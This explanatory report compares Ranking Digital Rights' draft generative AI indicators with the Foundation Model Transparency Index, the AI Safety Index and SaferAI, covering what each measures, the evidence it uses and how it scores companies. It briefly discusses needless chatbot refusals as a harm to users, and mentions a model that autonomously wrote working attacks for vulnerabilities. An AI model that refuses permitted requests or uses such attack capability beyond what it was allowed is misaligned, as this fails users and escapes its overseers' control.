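# Ranking Digital Rights and the AI company ratings that followed: what they measure, what evidence they use and how they hope to change companies

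## What is Ranking Digital Rights, and what did it ask of generative AI services?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) is a research and advocacy initiative that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for human rights. Since 2015 it has published the scores in an index that places companies on a common scale. RDR builds each score from indicators, the individual questions or criteria it uses to judge a company. Three newer ratings assess AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, covers what developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general AI models on which many products run. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored ten developers on 100 indicators. In the AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. SaferAI,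 also a non-profit, gives percentage scores to companies' published policies for limiting severe risks from their most capable models.

### Origins and structure of the RDR Index

Rebecca MacKinnon, an internet freedom activist, founded Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) in 2013 after writing *Consent of the Networked*, a book about the unaccountable power that governments and companies hold over people online. She wanted to examine companies' policies, find out which companies led and which lagged, and give all of them measurable steps for improvement. According to *The RDR Standards Story* (2023), the organization spent two years on research and consultation with the University of Pennsylvania to develop its first standards. The first Index came out in November 2015 and covered eight technology and eight telecommunications companies.

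In its *Methods & Standards*, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) bases its expectations on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that turned many of the Declaration's principles into law for the states that ratify it. It relies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights for the duties of businesses. Because the rights to privacy and free expression predate social media and chatbots, it was fairly easy for RDR to extend its work to new products. It only had to work out how each product affects those rights.

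The Index has 58 core indicators in three categories. In the governance category, RDR looks for evidence that a company has committed itself to human rights and has people and procedures to keep the commitment, such as senior oversight, staff training and regular assessments of how its products affect users' rights. The freedom of expression and information indicators cover the rules a company sets for its users, how it enforces them, and how it handles government demands to remove material. The privacy indicators cover what information the company collects about people, how it uses that information and how well it protects it. Each indicator is divided into questions called elements, on which a company can earn full, partial or no credit. The Index covers more than 300 aspects of company policy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025).

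The index grew from 35 indicators in 2017 to 58 in 2020, when RDR decided that many of the harms it was tracking came from the companies' business model and added indicators on targeted advertising and on the algorithms that select what users see. To keep old and new scores comparable, RDR grouped related indicators into families. For instance, the original indicator on remedies for users, G6, became G6a, and a new one on appeals against content moderation was labeled G6b. By 2023, RDR admitted that the expanded index was hard to understand and took new researchers a long time to learn. Even so, RDR and groups using its open methods had by then evaluated more than 200 companies in 46 countries.

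### Three institutional homes

RDR developed within New America, a think tank in Washington, and moved to the World Benchmarking Alliance on 1 January 2024. According to RDR's announcement of the move, the Alliance is a non-profit that tracks 2,000 companies on their part in meeting the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. RDR reported in its *Executive Summary* (2025) that it had dropped Yahoo, which had done comparatively well in earlier editions, from that year's Index because the company's private-equity ownership did not fit the Alliance's selection criteria.

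RDR left the Alliance in April 2026 and became an independent initiative under the fiscal sponsorship of Superbloom Design. Superbloom is responsible for compliance and fiduciary oversight, while RDR's leaders manage the work. Ranking Digital Rights' announcement, *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, describes funding cuts and hostile laws that had crippled or dissolved many civil society groups since early 2025, and pressure on the survivors to take corporate money. Ranking Digital Rights' *Who We Are* lists Jan Rydzak as executive director and MacKinnon as one of the advisers.

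### Standards for chatbots and image generators

RDR turned to generative AI in June 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. It began with Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, a set of general statements about what a company should disclose and do. The standards fall into five categories:

- Model: how the company built and tested the AI behind the service, and what it tells users about it.
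- Accountability: human rights governance, impact assessments, complaints and remedies.
- Policy enforcement: what users may not do, and what happens if they do it.
- User privacy: what the company collects from its users, including from their prompts, and who can see it.
- Security: protection against breaches, and fair treatment of researchers who report flaws.

Most of the new thinking went into the first category. RDR adapted much of the accountability, privacy and security material from the existing Index.

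The standards apply only to services that the general public can use directly and that produce text or static images. RDR named ChatGPT and DreamStudio, an image generator from Stability AI, as examples. The standards exclude systems that only other software can reach and experimental systems confined to researchers. Rogoff, Crabbe-Field and Nabors explained in *Introducing RDR’s Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* that RDR started with services because its mission concerns what users experience, and users generally do not deal with a foundation model directly. Other projects, including one at Stanford, were already evaluating the models. RDR also left out labour and environmental questions, which it considered beyond its expertise, and existential risk, which it thought had taken up too much of the debate.

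RDR looked only at services, but much of what matters to a user's rights happens earlier, when somebody trains the model, so RDR distinguished two kinds of service. A deployer runs on another company's foundation model, which it reaches through an application programming interface, a software connection between the two companies' systems. A flagship runs on a model made by the company that offers the service. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing was a deployer, since it used OpenAI's GPT-4 and added live web search. ChatGPT was a flagship, since it ran on OpenAI's own GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further) to converse more naturally. RDR called all modifications like these "extensions" and held both kinds of company fully responsible for the ones they made.

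For the underlying model, a flagship has to disclose what its own company did, while a deployer has to give users access to what the model's maker has disclosed. On several points, the deployer must also show that it checked whether the maker's work was good enough. With bias, for example, both should state the model's biases, explain what they did about bias in their own extensions, and point to an explanation of what was done in the original training. Only the deployer must also explain how it determined that the maker had done enough. If a user's complaint can only be settled with the model's maker, the deployer should take it up on the user's behalf.

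This is demanding for a small company. An app with a few employees has no power over what OpenAI or Google publishes, yet it would lose credit whenever its supplier failed to disclose something. But the app did choose its supplier, and suppliers have less reason to answer questions if nobody downstream asks them. RDR made a concession to deployers on the treatment of security researchers. It considered giving full credit only to deployers whose model provider promised not to sue people who reported flaws in good faith, but decided that this went too far. Instead, it asked deployers to look into the provider's practices and justify their choice.

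### The draft indicators

RDR rewrote the standards as indicators because general statements cannot be scored. It published a first draft in July 2023 as *Call for Feedback* (2023), took comments until 10 September, and issued a second version of *Call for Feedback* (2023) in October. The October version has 17 indicators made up of 64 elements, eight of which apply only to deployers. RDR added no new indicators for user privacy because it thought its core indicators already covered it. A service's final score would have combined the new indicators with a selection of the old ones.

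One question RDR put to reviewers was whether an ambitious company could meet the standard, technically and legally, within two years. RDR wanted to ask for more than companies were doing, but not for the impossible. On two issues, consent and unlearning, the technology available in 2023 forced it to choose between the standard it believed in and one that companies could reach.

#### Consent for training data (M5)

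In its core Index, RDR had called on companies not to train algorithms on personal information without explicit, opt-in consent. This is stricter than the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets companies rely on legal grounds other than consent. RDR kept this position for model extensions in M5, its draft indicator on training data. Under M5, a company should explain which personal information it used to extend the model and how it obtained affirmative consent from the people concerned. Affirmative consent requires an action, such as ticking a box, so leaving a pre-ticked box alone does not count.

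Developers had trained most foundation models on enormous quantities of material scraped from the public web, and Ranking Digital Rights judged that most providers could not meet an opt-in standard for that material then or in the near future. So the remaining element of M5 concerns only whether the company gives access to an explanation of "whether and how" the model's provider sought consent. A service can earn full credit even if the provider asked nobody, as long as the provider clearly explains why it was unable to seek consent and justifies training the model anyway.

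RDR weakened the requirement in steps. In June, it wanted the service to provide an assessment of how likely it was that the model's training had used personal information without opt-in consent. The July draft dropped that demand but still had a separate element on the provider's justification, which applied when a company fell short of full credit on the "whether and how" question. In October, RDR deleted that element and widened the acceptable excuse from the scale of the training data to scale "or another reason". Because RDR planned to average the elements, the deletion would have reduced the penalty for disclosing nothing. A company with a perfect record on its own extensions and nothing to show about consent for the underlying model would have kept half of the credit for M5 under the July draft and two thirds under the October one.

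More oddly, a company would also get two thirds under the October draft if it listed the personal information in its extensions and linked to its provider's explanation of why consent was impracticable, even if nobody had consented at any stage. The compromise can be defended, because if every service scores zero, the indicator can't distinguish companies that are open about scraping from those that are secretive, and that openness was worth having. But for the foundation model, M5 had become a measure of disclosure. A provider that did the hard work of getting consent would have earned the services built on its model no more credit than a provider that explained why it hadn't.

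#### Machine unlearning (M6)

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model already trained on it. Deleting a record from the training data is not enough, because the trained model stays the same. According to Rogoff and colleagues, the only way to do this for a foundation model in 2023 was to retrain it without the data, which cost tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Redoing an extension was much cheaper because companies generally use far smaller datasets for that.

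M6 therefore sets a stricter standard for a company's own extensions than for the foundation model. For its extensions, the company should explain how individuals can have the influence of their information removed promptly, and disclose when it will refuse. It gets only partial credit if the process is open only to users, because the data may also include people who have never used the service. For the foundation model, the company can earn full credit by giving its users access to a removal method, even if that method involves a significant delay or has exceptions.

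RDR envisaged that the provider would run a public channel where people could identify information about themselves. The provider would leave that information out when it trained the next version of the model, and eventually retire the old version. Until then, the old model would stay in use unchanged. This is a concession to providers, but a smaller one than in M5, because they still have to do something for the person who asks. RDR also hoped that the demand would push researchers towards cheaper methods of unlearning.

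The legal basis for M6 was less certain than RDR first suggested. In June, RDR said that the GDPR gives people a right to have an AI unlearn their data, subject to exceptions. A month later, in the draft indicators, it conceded that this right depends on an interpretation of the GDPR's right to erasure and that nobody had enforced it since the regulation took effect in 2018.

#### Counting refusals and account restrictions (PE3 and PE4)

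Large social media platforms publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend, and the core Index has indicators for both. RDR wanted the same from generative AI services. Under PE3, a company should publish how often it used each of its methods for restricting content, and how many restrictions it made under each of its rules. Chatbots and image generators usually restrict content by refusing to respond to a prompt. Under PE4, a company should publish the same two sets of figures for account restrictions, covering bans and temporary suspensions.

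Deployers should also give access to data on what the foundation model restricted under its maker's own rules. Ranking Digital Rights had given an example in its June standards, saying that a service should separate the prompts its own software blocked from those the model refused. PE4 has no such element because a foundation model is unlikely to be able to suspend the users of somebody else's service.

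RDR said it had never seen anyone explicitly demand these figures from generative AI services, and noted that the draft EU AI Act did not include them. It did not weaken this demand between July and October, but it dropped a plan to ask for appeals against refused prompts, reasonably arguing that a mistaken refusal harms a user much less than a mistaken suspension. Refusals are still worth counting, because ten thousand refusals under a vague rule can together restrict speech even when each one is trivial.

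It is less clear whether companies could produce meaningful numbers. A platform can log each post it deletes, and an AI service can similarly log each prompt its filter blocks. But a model can also decline within an ordinary reply, or answer half the question and avoid the rest, and somebody has to decide which of these count as restrictions. RDR defined a content restriction as an individual action to prevent content from appearing on the service, which leaves that decision largely to the companies. Two services could therefore follow the definition in good faith and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

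### What became of the scorecard

The indicators were meant for a Generative AI Accountability Scorecard. In June 2023, Rogoff and colleagues promised the scorecard for late that year. In July, Ranking Digital Rights wrote in *Provide Feedback on RDR’s Draft Generative AI Accountability Indicators* that it was coming "soon", and the October draft still gave autumn 2023 as the date.

The scorecard seems never to have come out. The World Benchmarking Alliance's list of RDR's milestones up to January 2024 does not include it, and RDR did not mention the project when it announced its change of host that month. The next edition of the Index, in 2025, did not include this work either. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) confirms that RDR used the same indicators as three years before. The 2025 edition covered some AI assistants, including Alexa and Siri, but only under those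 indicators. Its 14 companies did not include OpenAI or Stability AI, so the two services that RDR had used as its examples in 2023 were not scored. The move to the Alliance came just after the promised date and may well have pushed the scorecard aside, though this is a guess from the timing.

When Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) became independent in April 2026, it announced a new programme on the "transparency, power, and partnerships" of companies that supply generative AI. It gave no date and did not revive the scorecard by name. As of 4 December 2026, none of RDR's announcements presented results from the programme, and the newest was about an award of money from a data breach lawsuit. RDR may have published something smaller elsewhere on its website, which a notice says is still being updated to reflect its independence, but a set of scores for generative AI services would be hard to miss.

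## What does each rating measure?

The four ratings measure different things, even when they cover the same company. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores a company's policies towards its users. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) scores what a developer discloses about its most important foundation model. The AI Safety Index scores a company's safety practices. SaferAI scores only the text of a company's safety framework, which is its published policy on severe risks.

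The same conduct can therefore look good in one rating and bad in another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so a company gets the same credit whether or not it keeps its promises. What a rating measures also affects how companies rank. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues explained that Meta had made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also gives credit for things outside the framework, such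 as safety research.

### What the three AI ratings contain

FMTI groups its indicators by stage of a model's supply chain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, has 34 upstream indicators, which cover what goes into the model. Twenty of these concern data, nine concern computing power and its environmental cost, and five cover training methods, code, the cost of the model and the developer's organization chart. Another 30 indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model, what the developer allows users to do, and how the developer watches for harm after release.

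Most of these indicators measure whether information is public, so disclosing a bad practice earns the same point as disclosing a good one. A developer could disclose that it pays its data workers badly and still earn the point for "Data laborer practices". A few indicators reward an action, such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or paying outsiders to find flaws.

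The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in its July edition, has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6): tests for dangerous capabilities, and outside checks on them.
- Current Harms (9): four sets of safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against tampering, watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): how the company's framework deals with identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk.
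- Existential Safety (4): the company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure, and three indicators on whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (10): published instructions and behaviour rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and lobbying.

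Some of these indicators concern test results, others concern policies, and a few concern political positions. A company earns credit under Information Sharing for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. This indicator has little to do with sharing information, and a company with excellent safeguards could reasonably decline to sign. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

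The Safety Frameworks domain takes its four indicators from SaferAI, whose staff also supplied the evidence for them. The institute's reviewers do their own grading, but the two ratings are not fully independent in this domain.

SaferAI covers this one subject in much more detail. Its 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, adapting practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the score.

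The first dimension is risk identification. A company should list the known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how each could lead to harm. The second is risk analysis and evaluation. The company should state the most risk it will accept (its risk tolerance) in terms of probability and severity, then translate that into pairs of measurable thresholds. For instance, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, its safeguards must reach a matching level of effectiveness. The company should commit in advance to pausing development or deployment if the safeguards can't reach that level.

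Risk treatment covers security against theft of the model, barriers to misuse, and positive evidence of safety for cases where these safeguards are not enough. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them, including auditors and the board.

SaferAI checks whether a framework describes these processes but doesn't assess how good they are. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well on thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

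### Personal data and dangerous capabilities

Two issues show how far the ratings diverge. These are the indicators that come closest to each:

| Rating | Personal data in training | Testing for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| RDR draft indicators (October 2023) | M5 (consent); M6 (machine unlearning) | None. M3 (algorithmic auditing) covers rights, bias and security |
| FMTI (2025) | Usage data used in training; Notice of usage data used in training | Risks evaluation; Pre-deployment risk evaluation; External risk evaluation; Risk thresholds |
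| AI Safety Index (July 2026) | User Privacy, for users' data only | Dangerous Capability Evaluations; Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations; Human Uplift Trials; Pre-deployment External Safety Testing |
| SaferAI (2025) | None | Criteria on known risks, unknown risks and thresholds |

RDR's draft covers everyone whose information went into the training data, including people who have never used the service. FMTI used to come closer to this. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the first edition's 100 indicators, including "Personal information in data" and "Mitigations for privacy". Of the 14 developers, only the partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow that built the StarCoder model scored on the first of these.

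Neither indicator appears by name in the 2025 list. The nearest replacements concern a company's own users. They cover which products supply training data and how the company makes users aware of this, but telling users is a lower standard than getting their consent. A new indicator on web crawling covers the crawler's name and how to opt out, which mostly helps website owners rather than the people their sites describe. Wan and colleagues merged several older indicators into questions about how and why a developer processes its data. A developer that filters out personal information might mention it there, but the published definitions don't require it to.

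The AI Safety Index has the same limit, because its User Privacy indicator covers protecting user data from extraction, exposure or misuse by models. SaferAI rates plans for catastrophic risks, which don't obviously involve personal data. Only RDR's unused draft therefore covers a person whose address is on a scraped web page.

Ranking Digital Rights has a gap in its coverage of dangerous capabilities. Under M3, it expected regular internal assessments and independent audits of a model's effects on privacy, expression, access to information and discrimination, and of bias, security and the automated enforcement of the company's rules. Red-teaming by outsiders, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, could count as an audit. Rule enforcement would probably cover a test of whether a chatbot's filters block instructions for a weapon, but it would not cover a test of whether the model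 could design the weapon without those filters.

Under FMTI, each developer chooses which risks to consider. It can earn points for disclosing those risks, whether it evaluated them before release, which outsiders tested the model and what thresholds it set. The first two editions had separate indicators for unintentional harms, such as bias, and intentional ones, such as disinformation. The 2025 edition has a single set of risk indicators, which also covers the former headings of limitations and trustworthiness. Under the published definitions, a developer that tested only for bias and unreliable answers could apparently get the point for risk evaluation.

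The Future of Life Institute names specific capabilities, including cyberattacks, influence operations and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. It also has an indicator for elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out everything a model can do, because a dangerous model can look safe if testers don't try hard enough. Human uplift trials are controlled experiments that measure how much an AI system increases people's ability to cause harm. For all of this, the institute considers only assessments that a company has already carried out on its current models.

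SaferAI scores what companies promise in their frameworks. Its criteria cover which dangers a framework includes, why it leaves others out, and how the company will look for dangers that nobody has listed yet. The last criterion is useful because none of the 12 companies had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

### Which harms matter

Some of these gaps come from a disagreement about which harms deserve attention. RDR did not dismiss existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Rogoff and colleagues called it hypothetical but "not a completely far-fetched notion". They were concerned that it drew attention away from more immediate problems, especially those of marginalized people. They noted that technology executives were talking about existential threats, while human rights activists mostly saw such talk as a distraction from discrimination and inequality.

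The Future of Life Institute gives existential safety its own domain. It says that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject, and that prominent researchers consider planning for it urgent. The overall grade is an average of the six domains, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

Stelling and colleagues give another reason to deal with extreme risks before any catastrophe has happened. Other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents. But if an AI accident could be irreversible or global, such as the release of an engineered disease, there may be no chance to learn from it.

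RDR's argument and SaferAI's can both be right. A human rights group has limited attention and good reason to focus on people who are being harmed now. That is a reason to divide up the work between groups, and a company's plans for extreme risks may still be worth scoring.

Some dangerous capabilities already exist. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A model that can break into computers also threatens privacy, one of RDR's central concerns. M3 would not clearly have required a company to test for this capability.

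The institute admits that its coverage of present harms is thin. It says its benchmarks miss wrongful deaths, AI-associated psychosis, effects on education, concentration of power and environmental costs, among other things. In 2026 it narrowed the gap slightly by adding the indicators on safety incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain, but it still has no indicator for freedom of expression. The two organizations can judge the same refusal in opposite ways. Refusing a harmful request raises a model's score on safety benchmarks, while RDR's draft treats refusals as restrictions on content. A good chatbot should refuse some requests, so a rating that checks only for dangerous answers or only for needless refusals will miss failures of the other kind.

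FMTI partly covers labour and the environment, which RDR had left out. Three of its 2025 indicators concern the people who create training data, including their pay, location and legal protections. Earlier editions had seven indicators on this work, so it now carries less weight. Three other 2025 indicators cover the energy, carbon and water used in the final training run. RDR's main worry about labour was that AI would displace workers and concentrate wealth, but none of the four ratings seems to have an indicator for jobs lost to AI.

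### Services for RDR, models for Stanford

In 2023, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) and the Stanford researchers saw their work on services and on models as two parts of the same task. In its October draft, RDR called Stanford's work "complementary", referring to an earlier study of how well ten leading models complied with the draft EU AI Act.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) in turn cited RDR's index of companies as an iconic example of its kind, alongside the United Nations' Human Development Index. It also pointed readers to RDR's forthcoming scorecard for services downstream of foundation models. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's two lead authors, had already commented on early drafts of RDR's standards, and Rogoff and colleagues thanked him for this.

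The division was never strict, because a third of FMTI concerned what happens downstream of the model. The first edition already had indicators on enforcing rules against users and on appeals. In 2025, Wan and colleagues added one on publishing enforcement statistics, inspired by social media platforms' reports. RDR had asked for similar figures in PE3 and PE4 two years before. But the same revision removed the indicators on appeals and on justifying enforcement decisions, which also matter to a user who loses an account.

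FMTI also scores only companies that develop models. RDR's scorecard would have included deployers. Without that scorecard, no rating in this group covers the many apps that only build on a model from OpenAI or Google, because the other two ratings also concentrate on developers.

### Does FMTI measure transparency?

The sharpest criticism of FMTI came within weeks of its launch, when Nathan Lambert and three co-authors argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the index really measures "how well-documented a commercial product is". The paper also appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. All four writers had an interest in the matter, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model that the index scored, or belonged to institutions that had taken part.

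EleutherAI considers a model transparent if other researchers can examine and reproduce it, which requires access to the weights, the training data and the evaluation methods. By EleutherAI's count, releasing weights and data was worth only three of the 100 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 received half of the points for methods and basic model information, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. BLOOM-Z lost points on questions that made little sense for a research project, such as which industries used the model. Its creators could not know this because anyone could download the model, and finding out would have meant spying on users.

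Another objection was that companies could earn points by writing about possible harms. EleutherAI compared this to a gun manufacturer handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the manufacturer more transparent. Unlike a small research group, a large company could hire people to write a document for every indicator.

The Stanford team gave brief answers, which EleutherAI quoted in a revised version of the post. The team said that releasing weights earned points on six indicators, not one. EleutherAI admitted overlooking the indicator for full access to a model, but replied that OpenAI had earned the other five points for GPT-4 without releasing its weights. The team also said that a developer could earn the points on user data by stating that it did not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance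 everything that somebody might ask about. The Stanford team does not seem to have published a fuller reply.

Openness was worth more than the three points EleutherAI counted. Few points were for openness itself, as EleutherAI said, but a developer that releases its data and code can easily answer many other questions about them. In the first edition, according to Bommasani and colleagues, developers of open models averaged 53% on the upstream indicators, while other developers averaged 9%. EleutherAI also noted that open models scored higher overall.

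The objection about paperwork is harder to answer. It applies equally to RDR's M5, under which a company would have earned credit for explaining well why it lacked consent.

The 2025 revision partly addressed the criticism. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Open weights now have their own indicator. To score on reproducibility, a developer must publish the code and prompts it used in its evaluations. A developer no longer earns a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", because it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. EleutherAI had also complained that developers who rent computing power may not know how much energy they use. These developers can now earn the point by saying they don't know and naming the company that has the figure.

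Wan and colleagues attributed these changes to their experience with earlier editions, conversations with companies and developments in the industry, so the revision was not necessarily a response to EleutherAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also describes a change in the opposite direction, a deliberate shift towards companies and away from technology alone, with new indicators on matters such as organizational structure and oversight. The index leaves out academic and non-profit developers because their practices differ from those of companies, and the 2025 edition included no research collaboration like the one behind BLOOM-Z. EleutherAI had said that the index should be explicit if its aim was to evaluate service providers. The index is now more explicit about rating companies, though it still treats a good deal of corporate documentation as transparency.

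## What evidence does each rating use, and how does it become a score?

All four ratings get most of their evidence from the companies they rate, so a company can raise its scores just by publishing more. The ratings differ in which documents they accept, whether they also use information from outsiders, and how much they leave to the scorers' judgement.

### What counts as evidence

For its generative AI indicators, Ranking Digital Rights planned to examine only what companies had disclosed. It excluded internal policies and anything journalists or historians had written about a company. It made a small exception for what researchers could see for themselves, such as whether a public chatbot made it clear that users were talking to a machine. This rule lets anyone check a score by reading the same policy, but it also means that even a damning newspaper investigation could not lower a company's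 score.

SaferAI now uses even less evidence, reading only safety frameworks, though its first ratings, in 2024, also used model cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues explained that a framework is a lasting commitment, while a paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but outsiders can't tell whether a practice like this continues if the company's current framework leaves it out. SaferAI also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish a lot. These are good reasons, but under this approach a company gets no credit for a safety test it has carried out and published unless its framework also commits it to such tests.

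FMTI's 2025 evidence came from reports written either by the companies or by the FMTI team. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. They had at least four weeks to address all 100 indicators and could include information they had never published. The FMTI team wrote the reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI from public sources such as company websites, model cards and regulatory filings.

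The team also had an AI agent search the same sources. On average per company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators, but missed information that people had found on eight. It sometimes returned irrelevant material, so the team checked all its findings. Ten other companies the team approached did not take part. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

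Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mainly because they disclosed information the team could not have found. But secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as open weights or terms of use, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The method of reporting therefore probably explains much of the gap, but not all.

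The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index accepts the widest range of evidence: company documents, news reports, independent research and safety benchmark results. In April 2026 the institute also sent companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Because Chinese companies work under different rules and publish different information, the institute also gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation.

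This wider range of evidence can change a judgement based only on a company's policies. The institute found the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### Four worked scores

RDR's draft indicator M3, on algorithmic auditing, has five elements for a flagship, the kind of service that runs on its own company's model. Suppose that an invented company has the following record:

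- It commits to regular internal assessments of bias and security, but not of the other five areas that M3 lists: partial credit.
- It publishes a summary of the results: full credit.
- Outside red-teamers test the model for bias and security only: partial credit.
- It does not publish what they found: no credit.
- It gives access to information about its assessments and audits of the underlying foundation model: full credit.

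RDR planned to average the elements, but its draft did not set a value for partial credit. If partial credit is worth half, the company scores 60% on M3. If it is worth a quarter, the company scores 50%. A deployer would also be scored on a sixth element, how it checked its supplier's assessments. If it had the same record on the other five but disclosed nothing on the sixth, it would score 50% with partial credit worth half.

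The system is simple but coarse, because a company that assesses one of the seven areas gets the same partial credit as one that assesses six. M3 would have been only a small part of the final score.

A company's FMTI score is its total across 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. Anthropic scored 46, earning 3 of the 34 upstream points, 17 of the 30 model points and 26 of the 36 downstream points. Two team members scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled the other 138 cases by discussion.

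Companies then saw their initial scores and could correct or add to the evidence, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. That is more than the final gap between Google and OpenAI, so a company's score can depend a good deal on its willingness to argue its case. All points count equally, but some are much harder to earn than others. Every company earned the point for disclosing its terms of use, while only IBM and Writer earned the one for disclosing how much computing power the final training run took.

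SaferAI's researchers give each of their 65 criteria one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm commitment earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. They weight the criteria by importance to get a score for each of the four dimensions, which count equally. Anthropic scored 26% on risk identification, 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, 41% on risk treatment and 49% on risk governance:

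(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34% after rounding.

Although the arithmetic is exact, reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague passage deserves 25% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores so that readers can check them.

The AI Safety Index has no formula within a domain. Its reviewers read the evidence, weigh the indicators as they see fit and give each company a letter grade for the domain. The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, and then averages the six domains. Anthropic received these grades in July 2026:

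| Domain | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and Accountability | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values average 2.55, but the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.66. The institute probably averages the exact domain scores and rounds them down to letters only for display. For example, OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C, although it is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letter grades, as expected if the letters are rounded down.

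Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall grade. Without it, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would rise from 2.55 to 2.80, and the average of its exact scores would be somewhere between 2.85 and 2.93. Either average would give Anthropic a B- overall instead of a C+, but removing the domain would not change the order of the five companies that all three AI ratings cover.

### The latest scores

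The table covers every company in at least two of the ratings. A dash means the rating has no score for the company. "Included" means RDR scored the company in 2025, but the World Benchmarking Alliance did not state the company's overall score when it announced the results. The scales measure different things, so an FMTI score of 46 can't be compared with a SaferAI score of 34%.

| Company | RDR Index (2025) | FMTI (2025) | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | SaferAI (2025) |
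|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 46 | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | – | 35 | C (2.28) | 33% |
| Google | Included, as Alphabet | 41 | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | Included | 31 | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| xAI | – | 14 | F (0.65) | 16% |
| Amazon | Included | 39 | – | 18% |
| Microsoft | 50% | – | – | 18% |
| Alibaba | Included | 26 | D- (0.87) | – |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | – | 18 | F (0.33) | – |

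Only Google and Meta appear in all four ratings. RDR's 2025 Index doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic. The highest score in the index was Microsoft's 50%. RDR rated X, which is now part of xAI, but only as a social network.

Wan and colleagues give conflicting scores for two companies. One passage lists 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but the table lists 46 and 31, and the rest of the paper is consistent with the table. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also lists 31 for Meta.

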